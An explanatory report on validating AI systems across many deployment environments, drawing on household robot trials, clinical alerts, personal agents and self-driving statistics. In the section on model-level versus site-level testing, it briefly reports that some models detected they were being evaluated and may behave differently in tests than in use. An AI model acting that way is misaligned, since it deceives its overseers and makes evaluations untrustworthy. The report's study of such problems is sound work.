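# Validating AI behavior across many unique deployment environments

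## Why every home, clinic and user is a separate test

Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions of actual use. This differs from checking that the system meets its written specification, since a product can meet the specification and still fail its users. Validation is manageable when every copy of the system runs in much the same environment. According to *π0.5* (2025), a paper by the robotics company Physical Intelligence on its model for household robots, this is why most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses. Even a robot that adapts poorly to new surroundings can do well inside one building where the objects and their positions are known.

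Companies now sell AI systems for use in homes, clinics and personal accounts, which all differ in many small ways. Each copy of a system runs in its own *environment*, meaning everything outside the system that affects its behavior in that deployment, including the place, objects, people, data, connected tools and settings. No company can test its system in every environment, so the problem is how to justify confidence in the system's behavior where nobody has tested it.

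### Three cases

These cases are hypothetical, though companies sell or are developing products of all three kinds.

A household robot carries laundry between floors. In testing, it climbed straight stairs, winding stairs, and straight stairs with clutter on them, but its maker never tried it on winding stairs with clutter. One buyer lives in an old house with a winding staircase whose steps taper almost to nothing on the inner side. The family leaves its shoes on the wide outer side. The robot detects the shoes and steers around them, as it did with clutter in testing. This takes it to the narrow side, where it has no room to set a foot down, and it falls.

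The retailer Galaxus reported in its magazine that Roborock's Saros Rover, a robot vacuum with legs, should manage straight, curved or carpeted stairs as long as each step leaves enough space for its legs to move. The review site Vacuum Wars listed stair shape, surface, clutter and lighting among the open questions about how it would perform in real homes.

In the clinic case, a program called a deterioration alert reads vital signs and lab results from patients' records and warns staff when someone looks likely to get much sicker. It passed its tests on records from large hospitals, where bedside monitors update the breathing rate every few minutes. At a twelve-bed clinic that buys the program, nurses write readings on paper during their rounds and type them in at the end of the shift. When a value is missing, the program reuses the last one, which is sensible for short gaps. One patient's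 breathing speeds up at two in the afternoon, but the program keeps using the morning's normal rate until a nurse enters the new readings at seven. The alert sounds five hours late, even though the program calculated the score correctly from the data it had.

The last example is a personal agent, which is one kind of *general-purpose agent*, an AI system that carries out many kinds of task by taking actions through tools, accounts or a robot body. A user connects the agent to her email, calendar and payments. In spring she tells it to pay the builder's invoices without asking each time, and it saves the instruction. In autumn the builder emails a corrected invoice, under a new number, for a job that the calendar shows as finished. Her husband has already paid the original from his own bank account, which the agent cannot see. The agent matches the invoice to the job, finds no payment, and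 pays for the work a second time. Its tests had included standing instructions and corrected invoices, but every test account belonged to a household where one person paid the bills.

Testing conditions separately leaves out most of their combinations. If environments differ in only ten respects, with five common variants of each, a maker can easily cover the fifty variants but not the 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, complete combinations. The problem is smaller than that figure suggests, because a failure rarely depends on all ten respects. The fall on the stairs depended on two, and there are only 1,125 possible pairs of variants, many of which a single test home covers at once. The double payment depended on four (a standing permission, a renumbered invoice, a second payer and an account out of view), and there are 131,250 possible sets of four. Most of those sets are harmless, but nobody has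 a list of the ones that aren't.

### Where the differences come from

It helps to separate four sources of difference, because different people control them and they change at different speeds.

| Source of difference | Household robot | Deterioration alert | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical setting | Step depth, lighting, floor surface | Whether staff can hear the alert from the ward | Matters little, since the agent runs on a distant server |
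| Data and equipment | Camera condition, map of the house | Automatic monitors or paper, delay before entry | Invoice formats, years of old email |
| People and their habits | Shoes on the stairs, children underfoot | When nurses type, how many can respond | Two people paying bills, a shared calendar |
| Configuration (tools, permissions, memory) | Off-limits rooms, speed setting | Alert threshold, who receives the message | Connected accounts, standing permissions, stored instructions |

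Configuration can change in a minute without a site visit, while a staircase may stay the same for a century. Configuration matters a great deal for personal agents. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents within ChatGPT, and what each one can do depends on the accounts and services its user opens to it, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). At launch, all Dots ran on a single model, GPT-6 Astra, and each had its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Two Dots could therefore have identical code and model weights but work in environments with almost nothing in common.

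Makers and regulators use two terms to specify which of these varied settings a product is meant for. The *intended use* is the purpose, users and setting for which a maker offers a product, and a regulator judges the product against it. The *operating conditions* are the stated range of conditions in which the maker means the system to work, which vehicle engineers call the operational design domain. A site can fall within the intended use but outside the operating conditions. Suppose the maker offers the deterioration alert for adult inpatients, and the operating conditions include a fresh set of vital signs every hour. The twelve-bed clinic, which takes them less often, is then within the intended use but outside the operating conditions, possibly without anyone there knowing.

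*Distribution shift* occurs when the data or conditions in use differ from those a system was trained and tested on. The clinic's late entries are one example. A shift can also occur after a system has been working well. The clinic might have had automatic monitors when it bought the alert, then lost them to a budget cut a year later.

The *long tail* consists of the many conditions that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. If a thousand oddities each occur in one home in a thousand, independently of the rest, about 63% of homes will have at least one, even though a maker could reasonably dismiss any single oddity.

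### Failures in every copy and failures in some places

A failure common to all copies is very different from one that appears only in certain environments, even when both produce the same average failure rate. Suppose a fleet of household robots drops its load once in every thousand tasks. Every robot might do so at that rate in every home, or the robots in one home out of a thousand might drop their load every time, because of the stairs, while the rest never do.

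Suppose the maker tests the robot on fifty tasks in each of a hundred homes. If the fault is common to all copies, the maker should see about five drops, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. If the fault appears only in one home in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that the trial includes no such home, so the maker will most likely record a perfect score. If it then sells ten thousand robots, about ten households will get one that fails on every trip upstairs.

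The remedies differ too. A faulty software update can affect every copy on the same day, but one correction repairs them all. A problem specific to one home may need a fix there, such as the family with the tapering stairs moving its shoes. Many failures have both shared and local causes. Every copy of the deterioration alert carries the last value forward, but this does harm only where staff enter readings late. An engineer who examined only the program could read that rule and approve it.

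### One test for the model, or one for each site

One response is to make the model so general that differences between environments stop mattering. Supporters argue that because every copy runs the same model, a broad enough test of the model tests every copy. People already accept something similar for drivers, who pass one test in one town and may then drive in places the examiner never saw. This approach requires little testing per copy, and each improvement reaches everyone. There is also evidence for it from Physical Intelligence, which found that its robot model, after training in about 100 environments, performed almost as well as a version trained in the test environment itself.

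The rival view holds that performance depends on both the model and the site where it is used, so a score for the model alone is incomplete. Some clinical models, for example, do well at one hospital and worse at another. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, gives this view more general support. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, and says that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Makers often embed a model in a larger system and workflow, which creates cases that benchmarks do not currently measure. The same input can also produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models have even detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in a test than in use. The report collects problems raised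 by practitioners and researchers, but does not measure how much performance varies from site to site. It recommends monitoring after release, which is a weaker requirement than a separate test at every site.

Both views have problems when taken literally. Robots so far generalize only partly to new places. The robotics company Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). "The same model" may also be several models. Forlini reported that OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks among several models in November 2026 to save computing power, so the model may vary with the task. The other view would require testing every site, which for a product with millions of users would cost more than the product could earn. Each result would also start to become outdated as soon as someone rearranged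 the furniture or connected a new account.

Much of the disagreement is about where the remaining failures come from. The robot's cameras can capture the tapering stair, so a model that judges steps better will do so in every house, and the general-model argument is strongest there. The husband's payment and the afternoon's breathing rate are missing from the data that the systems receive, and even a better model can't recover a number that exists only on paper. It could still report that its latest reading was five hours old, or ask before paying. That would help, but somebody would still have to check that the warning reached a person who could act on it. For the clinic and the payment account, then, the model-and-site view looks stronger at present.

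### The scale in late 2026

Personal agents have quickly multiplied the number of environments. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. A Ukrainian news report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), lists connecting the agent to email and calendars among the popular uses and adds that Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that shopping was the most common use and that purchases averaged over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits because volumes were higher than anyone at Meta had expected.

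The number of accounts alone is a poor guide to risk. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by *exposure*, the amount of use, such as miles, patients or tasks. According to Osmonbekov, a quarter of Muse's adopters use it daily, which is about 2.5 million people, but the number of tasks they hand over is a separate figure. A hundred mistaken payments in ten thousand purchases would be a failure rate 100 times higher than a hundred in a million.

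OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, 2026, about two months after subscribers on a $100 plan got access. According to Forlini, the company told reporters it had used that time to make Dots more reliable with its "power user audience". Testing in real accounts is valuable, but these users were eager early adopters. Newcomers may connect different accounts and check the agent's work less often, so the wider release could itself cause a distribution shift. OpenAI's LifeVal test measures agents on everyday tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. A good score on groceries is weak evidence that an agent will do well in a household where two people order them. OpenAI's and Meta's agents also act proactively, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents as a selling point, so the user may not be watching when something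 goes wrong.

Home robots are at a much earlier stage. 1X has taken orders for its humanoid NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. It aims to build 10,000 robots in its California factory's first year. That is far fewer than Muse's ten million, but a robot that misjudges a staircase can hurt someone. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* described the company's approach as partly to ship and iterate, with internal testing, including a home testing program, before robots reach customers. Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that, as of July, NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

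Other industries faced the problem of too many sites long before AI agents. Building codes set minimum rules for construction, and inspectors check individual buildings against them. Post-market surveillance means collecting and analyzing safety information about a medical device after it goes on sale. Fleet telemetry is data that many deployed copies of a product, such as a car, automatically send to its maker.

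## What tests in a sample of environments can show

A maker that cannot test its robot in every home can test it in some and draw conclusions about the rest. How well those conclusions hold depends mostly on how many homes it tests in. The number of trials, or attempts at a task, matters much less because every trial in one home involves the same stairs, lighting and furniture. A robot could climb one straight flight ten thousand times without encountering the tapering steps that caused the fall in the earlier example.

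### Thirty homes without a failure

Suppose a maker picks n homes at random from all the homes where people will use its robot, and the robot passes in every one. Call a home unsafe if the robot would fail the maker's test there, and let p be the share of homes that are unsafe. Each randomly chosen home is safe with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n homes are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, an analyst rules out any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

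p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If tests in 30 randomly chosen homes find none unsafe, then at 95% confidence the share of all homes that are unsafe could be anywhere from zero to 9.5%.

For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, says the rule has been in the medical literature since 1975 and also works for subgroups. A subgroup has a smaller sample, so its bound is higher. If six of the 30 homes have winding stairs, the exact bound for homes with winding stairs is 39%. A maker can also ask for more than 95% confidence, using a more general formula of the kind that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for early safety trials. At 99% confidence,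 up to 14% of homes could still be unsafe after 30 clean ones.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 homes requires testing about 30,000 homes without a failure, three times the number of humanoids 1X aims to build in its factory's first year. If one home has a failure, the requirement rises to about 47,000. The target is reasonable, since a failure rate of one in 10,000 across the ten million accounts on Meta's Muse would still leave a thousand people with an agent that fails them.

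Makers usually know something about a robot before the trial, from simulations, results from earlier versions and an understanding of how it works. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the trial results through a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p seemed beforehand. A prior that makes every value of p equally plausible barely changes the answer, giving a bound of 9.2% after 30 clean homes. A bound of one in 10,000 from so few homes requires a prior that already makes larger values very unlikely. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the earlier evidence, so somebody has to check whether that evidence is strong enough to justify it.

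### Why more trials in the same home add little

If the robot makes 100 attempts in each of the 30 homes and never fails, its maker might divide 3 by 3,000 and announce a failure rate below one in a thousand attempts. That calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Attempts in the same home usually aren't independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation among the reasons robot trials may be correlated. Earlier attempts can also change the conditions for later ones. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts from whatever state the previous jobs left behind, so the paper recommends treating each whole run as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence within runs.

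The usual measure of this dependence is ρ, the correlation between the results of two attempts in the same home. The home makes no difference when ρ is 0, and when ρ is 1, every attempt in a home ends the same way, so a second attempt adds no information.

A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Let each result have variance σ², and let the robot make m attempts in a home. The sum of the m results has variance mσ², plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attempts. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the home's average:

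(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the attempts were independent, the variance would be only σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

In Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Treating all 420 attempts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about ±5 percentage points. If Figure made 14 attempts in each home and ρ was 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, the effective sample would be about 117 attempts, and the margin would grow to about ±9 points.

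Both inputs are assumptions. The value of 0.2 is there for illustration, and the equal split may be wrong. According to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), another Chinese report, Figure made 140 attempts at each of three tasks. Since 140 does not divide by 30, some homes must have had more attempts at a given task than others. The margin depends heavily on ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error |
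|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 420 | ±5 points |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 183 | ±7 points |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 117 | ±9 points |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 56 | ±13 points |
| 1 | 14 | 30 | ±18 points |

Figure's executives said that the robots succeeded at least once in every home, 爱范儿 reported, which narrows the range for ρ a little. If ρ were 1, about 13 of the 30 homes would have had no successes. For smaller values, the chance of a success in every home can be estimated with the beta-binomial, a standard model of how success rates vary between homes. With 14 attempts per home, that chance is only about 3% if ρ is 0.5, but about 70% if ρ is 0.2. This ignores differences between the three tasks, but it suggests that ρ is below 0.5. It does little to distinguish 0.2 from 0.1 or 0.

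The formula also shows why a maker should spend its testing budget on more homes rather than more attempts in each home. If ρ is 0.2, doubling the attempts in each of the 30 homes, from 14 to 28, raises the effective sample only from 117 to 131. Doubling the number of homes instead raises it to 233. The effective sample from 30 homes can never exceed 30/0.2, or 150, however many attempts the robot makes.

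A test account for a personal agent costs far less than a test home, and a company could create 30,000 accounts in an afternoon. But if it generated them from one template, every account might belong to a household where one person pays the bills. The 30,000 accounts would then be no more useful than one for finding the double payment.

When a trial records no failures, an analyst cannot estimate the correlation ρ, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) reports no adverse events in 10,249 treatments of 2,424 children with a protective tooth coating. Because the researchers could not estimate how strongly results for the same child were correlated, they calculated bounds for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. With no correlation, the rule of three gives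 at most about one event in 3,400 treatments. With complete correlation, only the number of children counts, and the bound weakens to about one in 800. A robot maker whose trial had no failures could publish the same kind of range.

Repeated trials in one home can still measure how well the robot does there, but many are needed. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, ran ten trials per task and put the uncertainty for a single task at about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about individual tasks. By the same arithmetic, 14 attempts in one home would leave a margin of about ±26 points, so a trial like Figure's can estimate the average across homes much better than it can identify the homes where the robot does badly.

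### The average site and the next site

People who buy a robot or a clinical alert want to know how well it will work at the one site where they will use it. *Random-effects models* help answer this by treating the tested sites as draws from a larger population of sites. In the simplest version, each site's success rate is an overall average plus a site-specific deviation, and the deviations have a standard deviation of τ. The analyst estimates τ from how much more the sites differ than chance alone would explain. Military testers apply the same approach to days instead of sites. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how the technique accounts for day-to-day variation in a system's performance while letting testers generalize beyond the few days they observed.

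*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, applies statistical models of this family to language models, with test questions in the role of sites. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the questions in the test) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider population of similar questions). For a robot, these correspond to its success rate in the 30 homes and its success rate in all homes like them. The rate for all such homes is more uncertain because the choice of homes adds error. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the findings, says that some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

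In another example from the announcement, the tested language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of problems about tables of data and a set about logical fallacies. Their results on the table problems varied more from question to question, but less when the same question was repeated, than their results on the fallacies. The averages alone would not have shown this difference. Researchers can similarly use a random-effects model to distinguish a robot that always fails in a few homes from one that fails occasionally in all of them, if they run several trials in each home.

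These models also allow *partial pooling*, in which a site with little data borrows from the others. The estimate for a site is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. The weight on the site's own result is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of observations at the site and σ² is the variance of a single observation. Suppose a deterioration alert catches 80% of deteriorating patients on average, and the rates at different clinics have a standard deviation of 8 points. A new clinic has had ten such patients, and the alert caught five. Its own rate is 50%, but ten patients are weak evidence. The weight comes to 0.29, so the pooled estimate is about 71%. If the clinic had seen 200 patients and the alert had caught 100 of them, the weight would be 0.89 and the estimate about 53%.

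Borrowing works well when nobody has a reason to think the new clinic differs from the others, but the twelve-bed clinic's paper charts are such a reason. The model would pull the clinic's poor early results toward the average of hospitals with automatic monitors, which might delay the discovery that the alert doesn't work there. An analyst can add the charting method to the model so that the clinic's estimate borrows mainly from other clinics that use paper. That requires someone to have recorded the charting method and tested a few such clinics.

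The same model yields two intervals that readers easily confuse. A *confidence interval* for the average shows how uncertain the mean of all sites is. A *prediction interval* gives the range where the next site's result will probably fall. Suppose the maker measures the alert very precisely at 16 clinics and finds an average of 80%, again with a standard deviation of 8 points between clinics. The standard error of the average is 8/√16, or 2 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%. The prediction interval must also include the variation between clinics. Its standard error is √(8² + 2²), or about 8.2 points, so it runs from about 64% to 96%. Quadrupling the trial to 64 clinics narrows the confidence interval to about ±2 points, but the prediction interval remains about ±16 because testing more clinics doesn't reduce the variation between them.

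Real clinical models show gaps of this size. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) discuss a model of the risk of dying in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers had tested on 24 patient cohorts in 16 countries. The model's average c-statistic was 0.77. The c-statistic is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.63, which is poor, to 0.87, which is good. Predictions of the number of deaths were even less dependable, with an interval for actual deaths of 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

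For Figure's robots, an assumed ρ of 0.2 implies that the true success rate varies between homes with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The average might be known to within 9 points while the next home's rate could be almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even a well-estimated 95% prediction interval leaves out one site in twenty by design. It also depends on an assumed distribution of the differences between sites, commonly a bell curve, and is least reliable for very unusual sites and for rare failures with extreme consequences.

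### Whether the tested sites resemble the rest

All of these formulas depend on how the maker chose its sites. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance as an average over a distribution of real-world environments, and assumes that the tester draws environments independently from that distribution. If the tester draws from a different distribution, the interval describes performance over that distribution instead. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot control programs, includes the extreme case in which every trial is run in the same environment. Its statistical method remains valid in that case, but only because the distribution consists of a single environment.

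Hardly any robot maker has a list of all the homes where people will use its robots, so makers test in homes they can access. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company rented its 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Even a random sample of rentals there would support conclusions only about rental homes in one prosperous region. The 极客公园 reporter thought the homes in the video still looked like well-lit show homes. 爱范儿 noted that rented homes might lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet or charging cables in the sofa. Neither outlet measured the clutter, but if the rentals were tidier than lived-in homes, the 56% would probably be too high for ordinary buyers. A comparison of two robots in the same homes would be less distorted, since both would benefit from the tidy floors.

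Volunteers cause a similar problem. People who join a home trial may be more patient with machines than later buyers, live in larger homes, or tidy up before the robot arrives. Suppose the robot passes in all 300 volunteers' homes, and all of those homes are tidy. The bound on the failure rate in tidy homes is then 1%. If 40% of later buyers have cluttered homes, the robot could fail in all of them, because the trial included no cluttered homes. The bound over all buyers is then nearly 41%, and testing another 300 tidy homes would hardly change it.

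Hospitals that take part in research can differ from other hospitals too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centers. At specialist oncology centers, 26% of patients had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at the other centers. Every model separated malignant from benign tumors better at the oncology centers. A maker that tested a model only there would have overestimated how well it would work in ordinary clinics.

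A site can also be unsafe even if nothing goes wrong during the test. For trials with no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Garcia and colleagues called parents after every treatment, but two of their three trials counted only events in the first seven days, so they would have learned of a later reaction only if a parent mentioned it at another time.

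For AI systems the delay may be much longer. The agent that paid the builder twice had saved its standing instruction in spring and made its mistake in autumn, so a two-week trial of that account would have found nothing. If a test reveals the problem in only a fraction d of unsafe sites, the upper bound on the share of unsafe sites after n clean results becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/d. With 30 clean homes and a test that catches half of the unsafe ones, the bound rises from 9.5% to 19%. If the test catches only one in twenty, the bound exceeds 100%, so the trial rules out nothing. The maker usually has to guess d because it has no known unsafe homes on which to try the test.

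The population of environments may also change over time. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, which researchers checked against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed, so checking the ranking alone would not have revealed the growing error.

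Homes and accounts can change faster than that, and the AI system changes too. A test of last month's model is weak evidence of how this month's will behave if an update has changed how the robot judges steps. The margins of error discussed above don't cover such changes. *Physical AI* notes that intervals for success rates do not establish robustness to distribution shift. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching an error limit to individual outputs, also depends on new cases resembling old ones.

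### Choosing some sites on purpose

Random sampling is wasteful when the maker already knows which types of home are likely to cause trouble. If 5% of homes have winding stairs, a random sample of 100 homes will include about five of them, and even if the robot passes in all five, the bound for that type is 45%. *Stratified sampling* divides homes into types and samples at random within each. If the maker tests 50 homes with winding stairs and 50 without, and the robot passes in all of them, the bound for homes with winding stairs falls to about 6%.

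However, only 50 homes now represent the 95% of buyers without winding stairs, so the bound for all homes together weakens from 3.0% to about 5.5%. The maker also has to know what share of buyers has each type of home to calculate the overall rate. If winding stairs are twice as common as it believed, the overall estimate will be wrong, and testing more homes won't correct it. Stratification also helps only with features that the maker thought to list, and few makers would have a category for households where two people pay the same builder.

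Some testers go further and pick the hardest sites they can find, which is a much more efficient way to discover faults than random sampling. If one home in a thousand has a dangerous kind of staircase, a maker would need to visit about 3,000 random homes for a 95% chance of seeing one. An engineer who suspects that such stairs are a problem can find one with a few phone calls. Testing at difficult sites also shows the maker more about what to fix than a good average result would.

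The bounds derived above assume a random sample of sites, so they don't apply to hand-picked ones. Thirty homes without a failure don't support the 9.5% figure if they were chosen for their difficulty. The maker can argue that a robot that copes with the worst homes will cope with easier ones, and for some hazards this is reasonable. A robot that sees a dark sock on a dark carpet will probably see it in good light. But the argument depends on the maker ranking difficulty correctly, which is hard when hazards combine. In the earlier example, the robot handled cluttered straight stairs and clear winding stairs, either of which might have been on a list of difficult sites, but it fell in a home where the stairs were both cluttered and winding. The twelve-bed clinic might have been left off such a list, since a small ward with few patients looks like an easy place to use an alert.

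A maker can combine some of the advantages of random and hand-picked samples by choosing homes at random but giving difficult homes a higher chance of selection. If it records each home's probability of selection, it can give the over-represented homes less weight and still estimate the failure rate for all homes. This requires every home to have some chance of selection, and the unequal weights usually widen the margin of error unless failures are concentrated in the homes sampled more heavily. If this is impractical, the maker can use a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a separate set of difficult homes to look for faults. It should report the two results separately, because the average across 30 random homes and 30 hand-picked ones would not describe any real group of buyers.

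## Failures too rare for testing to meet

Testing at difficult sites uncovers faults that a maker can then fix. These fixes make the product much safer if a few kinds of fault cause most of the failures. But if the failures come from a vast number of kinds, each very rare, a maker can fix faults for years and barely change the failure rate. Engineers first worked through this problem for self-driving cars, where the failures that matter most are also among the rarest.

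### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation uses the same zero-failure bound as before, with miles in place of homes.

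A real fleet will have some deaths, which raises the required mileage. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which at the benchmark rate means driving 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a tester needs 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far, and a larger fleet would finish sooner but still need the same total mileage. If the cars are only 5% safer, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles.

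Common harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a self-driving car would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its rate is no higher.

These figures also assume that the car stays the same throughout testing, but a developer that fixes faults along the way is testing a series of slightly different cars.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

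In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used two hypothetical cases to show when fixing faults works. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its maker tests it for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles on average. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

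If a kind of surprise turns up λ times on average during testing, and its occurrences are independent, the chance that testing misses it altogether is e^(−λ). For the first car, λ is 10, so testing almost never misses a kind. For the second car, λ is 0.01, so testing misses 99% of kinds.

| After a billion test miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises recorded | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
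| Kinds seen at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises once the maker has fixed every kind it saw | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The second maker has fixed ten times as many faults as the first, but its car is about 1% safer than when testing began. It would have to test for about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises.

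Real products probably face a mixture of common and rare surprises, which can make early test results misleading. Suppose half of a car's surprises come from 50 of the more common kinds and half from 50,000 of the very rare ones. The first 230 million miles of testing and fixing would cut the rate of surprises by about 45%, but the next 770 million would cut it by only another five percentage points or so. A maker that drew a trend line through the early results would expect a much safer car than it got. Koopman argued in a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that a heavy tail of surprises could keep a simple "drive/fail/fix" process from ever reaching acceptable safety.

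The arithmetic is optimistic in assuming that every fix works. In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts this for cars that run on a single large neural network. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for its buses. He suspects that when such a network has learned an unwanted behavior, engineers struggle to work out which new training examples would remove it.

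A car could face 100,000 kinds of surprise because ordinary things can combine in a great many ways. In Koopman's example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should stay put until the worker turns it around. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this combination. Shoes caused the same kind of problem for the robot that fell on the winding stairs.

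*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, considers a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem, and puts the number of places for problems at 100⁶, or a trillion. That figure counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets, still far too many to fix one by one. A reader replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that the self-driving failures of the time mostly had simple causes, such as software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. The objection is fair. Counting combinations shows that a long tail could exist, but measuring how much of the risk lies in it requires failure records.

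### The curse of rarity

In their 2024 commentary *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng argue that the essential problem is that dangerous events are so rare, among so many varying conditions, that nearly all the available data contain no information about them. They call this the *curse of rarity* and argue that it, rather than the long tail, is the right thing to worry about.

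The curse affects training as well as testing. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating which way to adjust its parameters from a batch of examples. Suppose only one example in a million is dangerous and the rest contribute nothing useful on average. Under some simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if the calculation kept only the dangerous examples. They write that standard remedies for unbalanced data usually handle imbalances below a thousand to one, while those in driving often exceed a million to one. The problem grows as cars get safer, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

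Koopman's two cars have the same overall rate of surprises, so they need the same number of miles to demonstrate that rate. Liu and Feng are right that the shape of the tail doesn't matter for this purpose, but it matters a great deal to a maker deciding whether to keep finding and fixing faults.

### Estimating what testing has missed

Koopman's two makers could tell their situations apart by checking how often surprises repeat. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

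chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (total observations)

Suppose a household robot fails 20 times in a trial. Shoes on the stairs cause eight of the failures, a dark rug five and a glass door three. The other four each have a different cause, such as a cat asleep in the laundry basket. Because four of the 20 failures are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 20%. This estimate comes from removing each failure from the record in turn and checking whether the other 19 include one of the same kind. Only the four one-off failures have no match, so four of the 20 would have been new.

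In Koopman's second case, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of kinds seen only once, so the next surprise has a 99% chance of being a new kind. After the maker fixes everything it has seen, surprises will still occur at a rate of about 0.99 per million miles, which is the 990 divided by the billion test miles. The maker can calculate this rate without knowing how many kinds there are.

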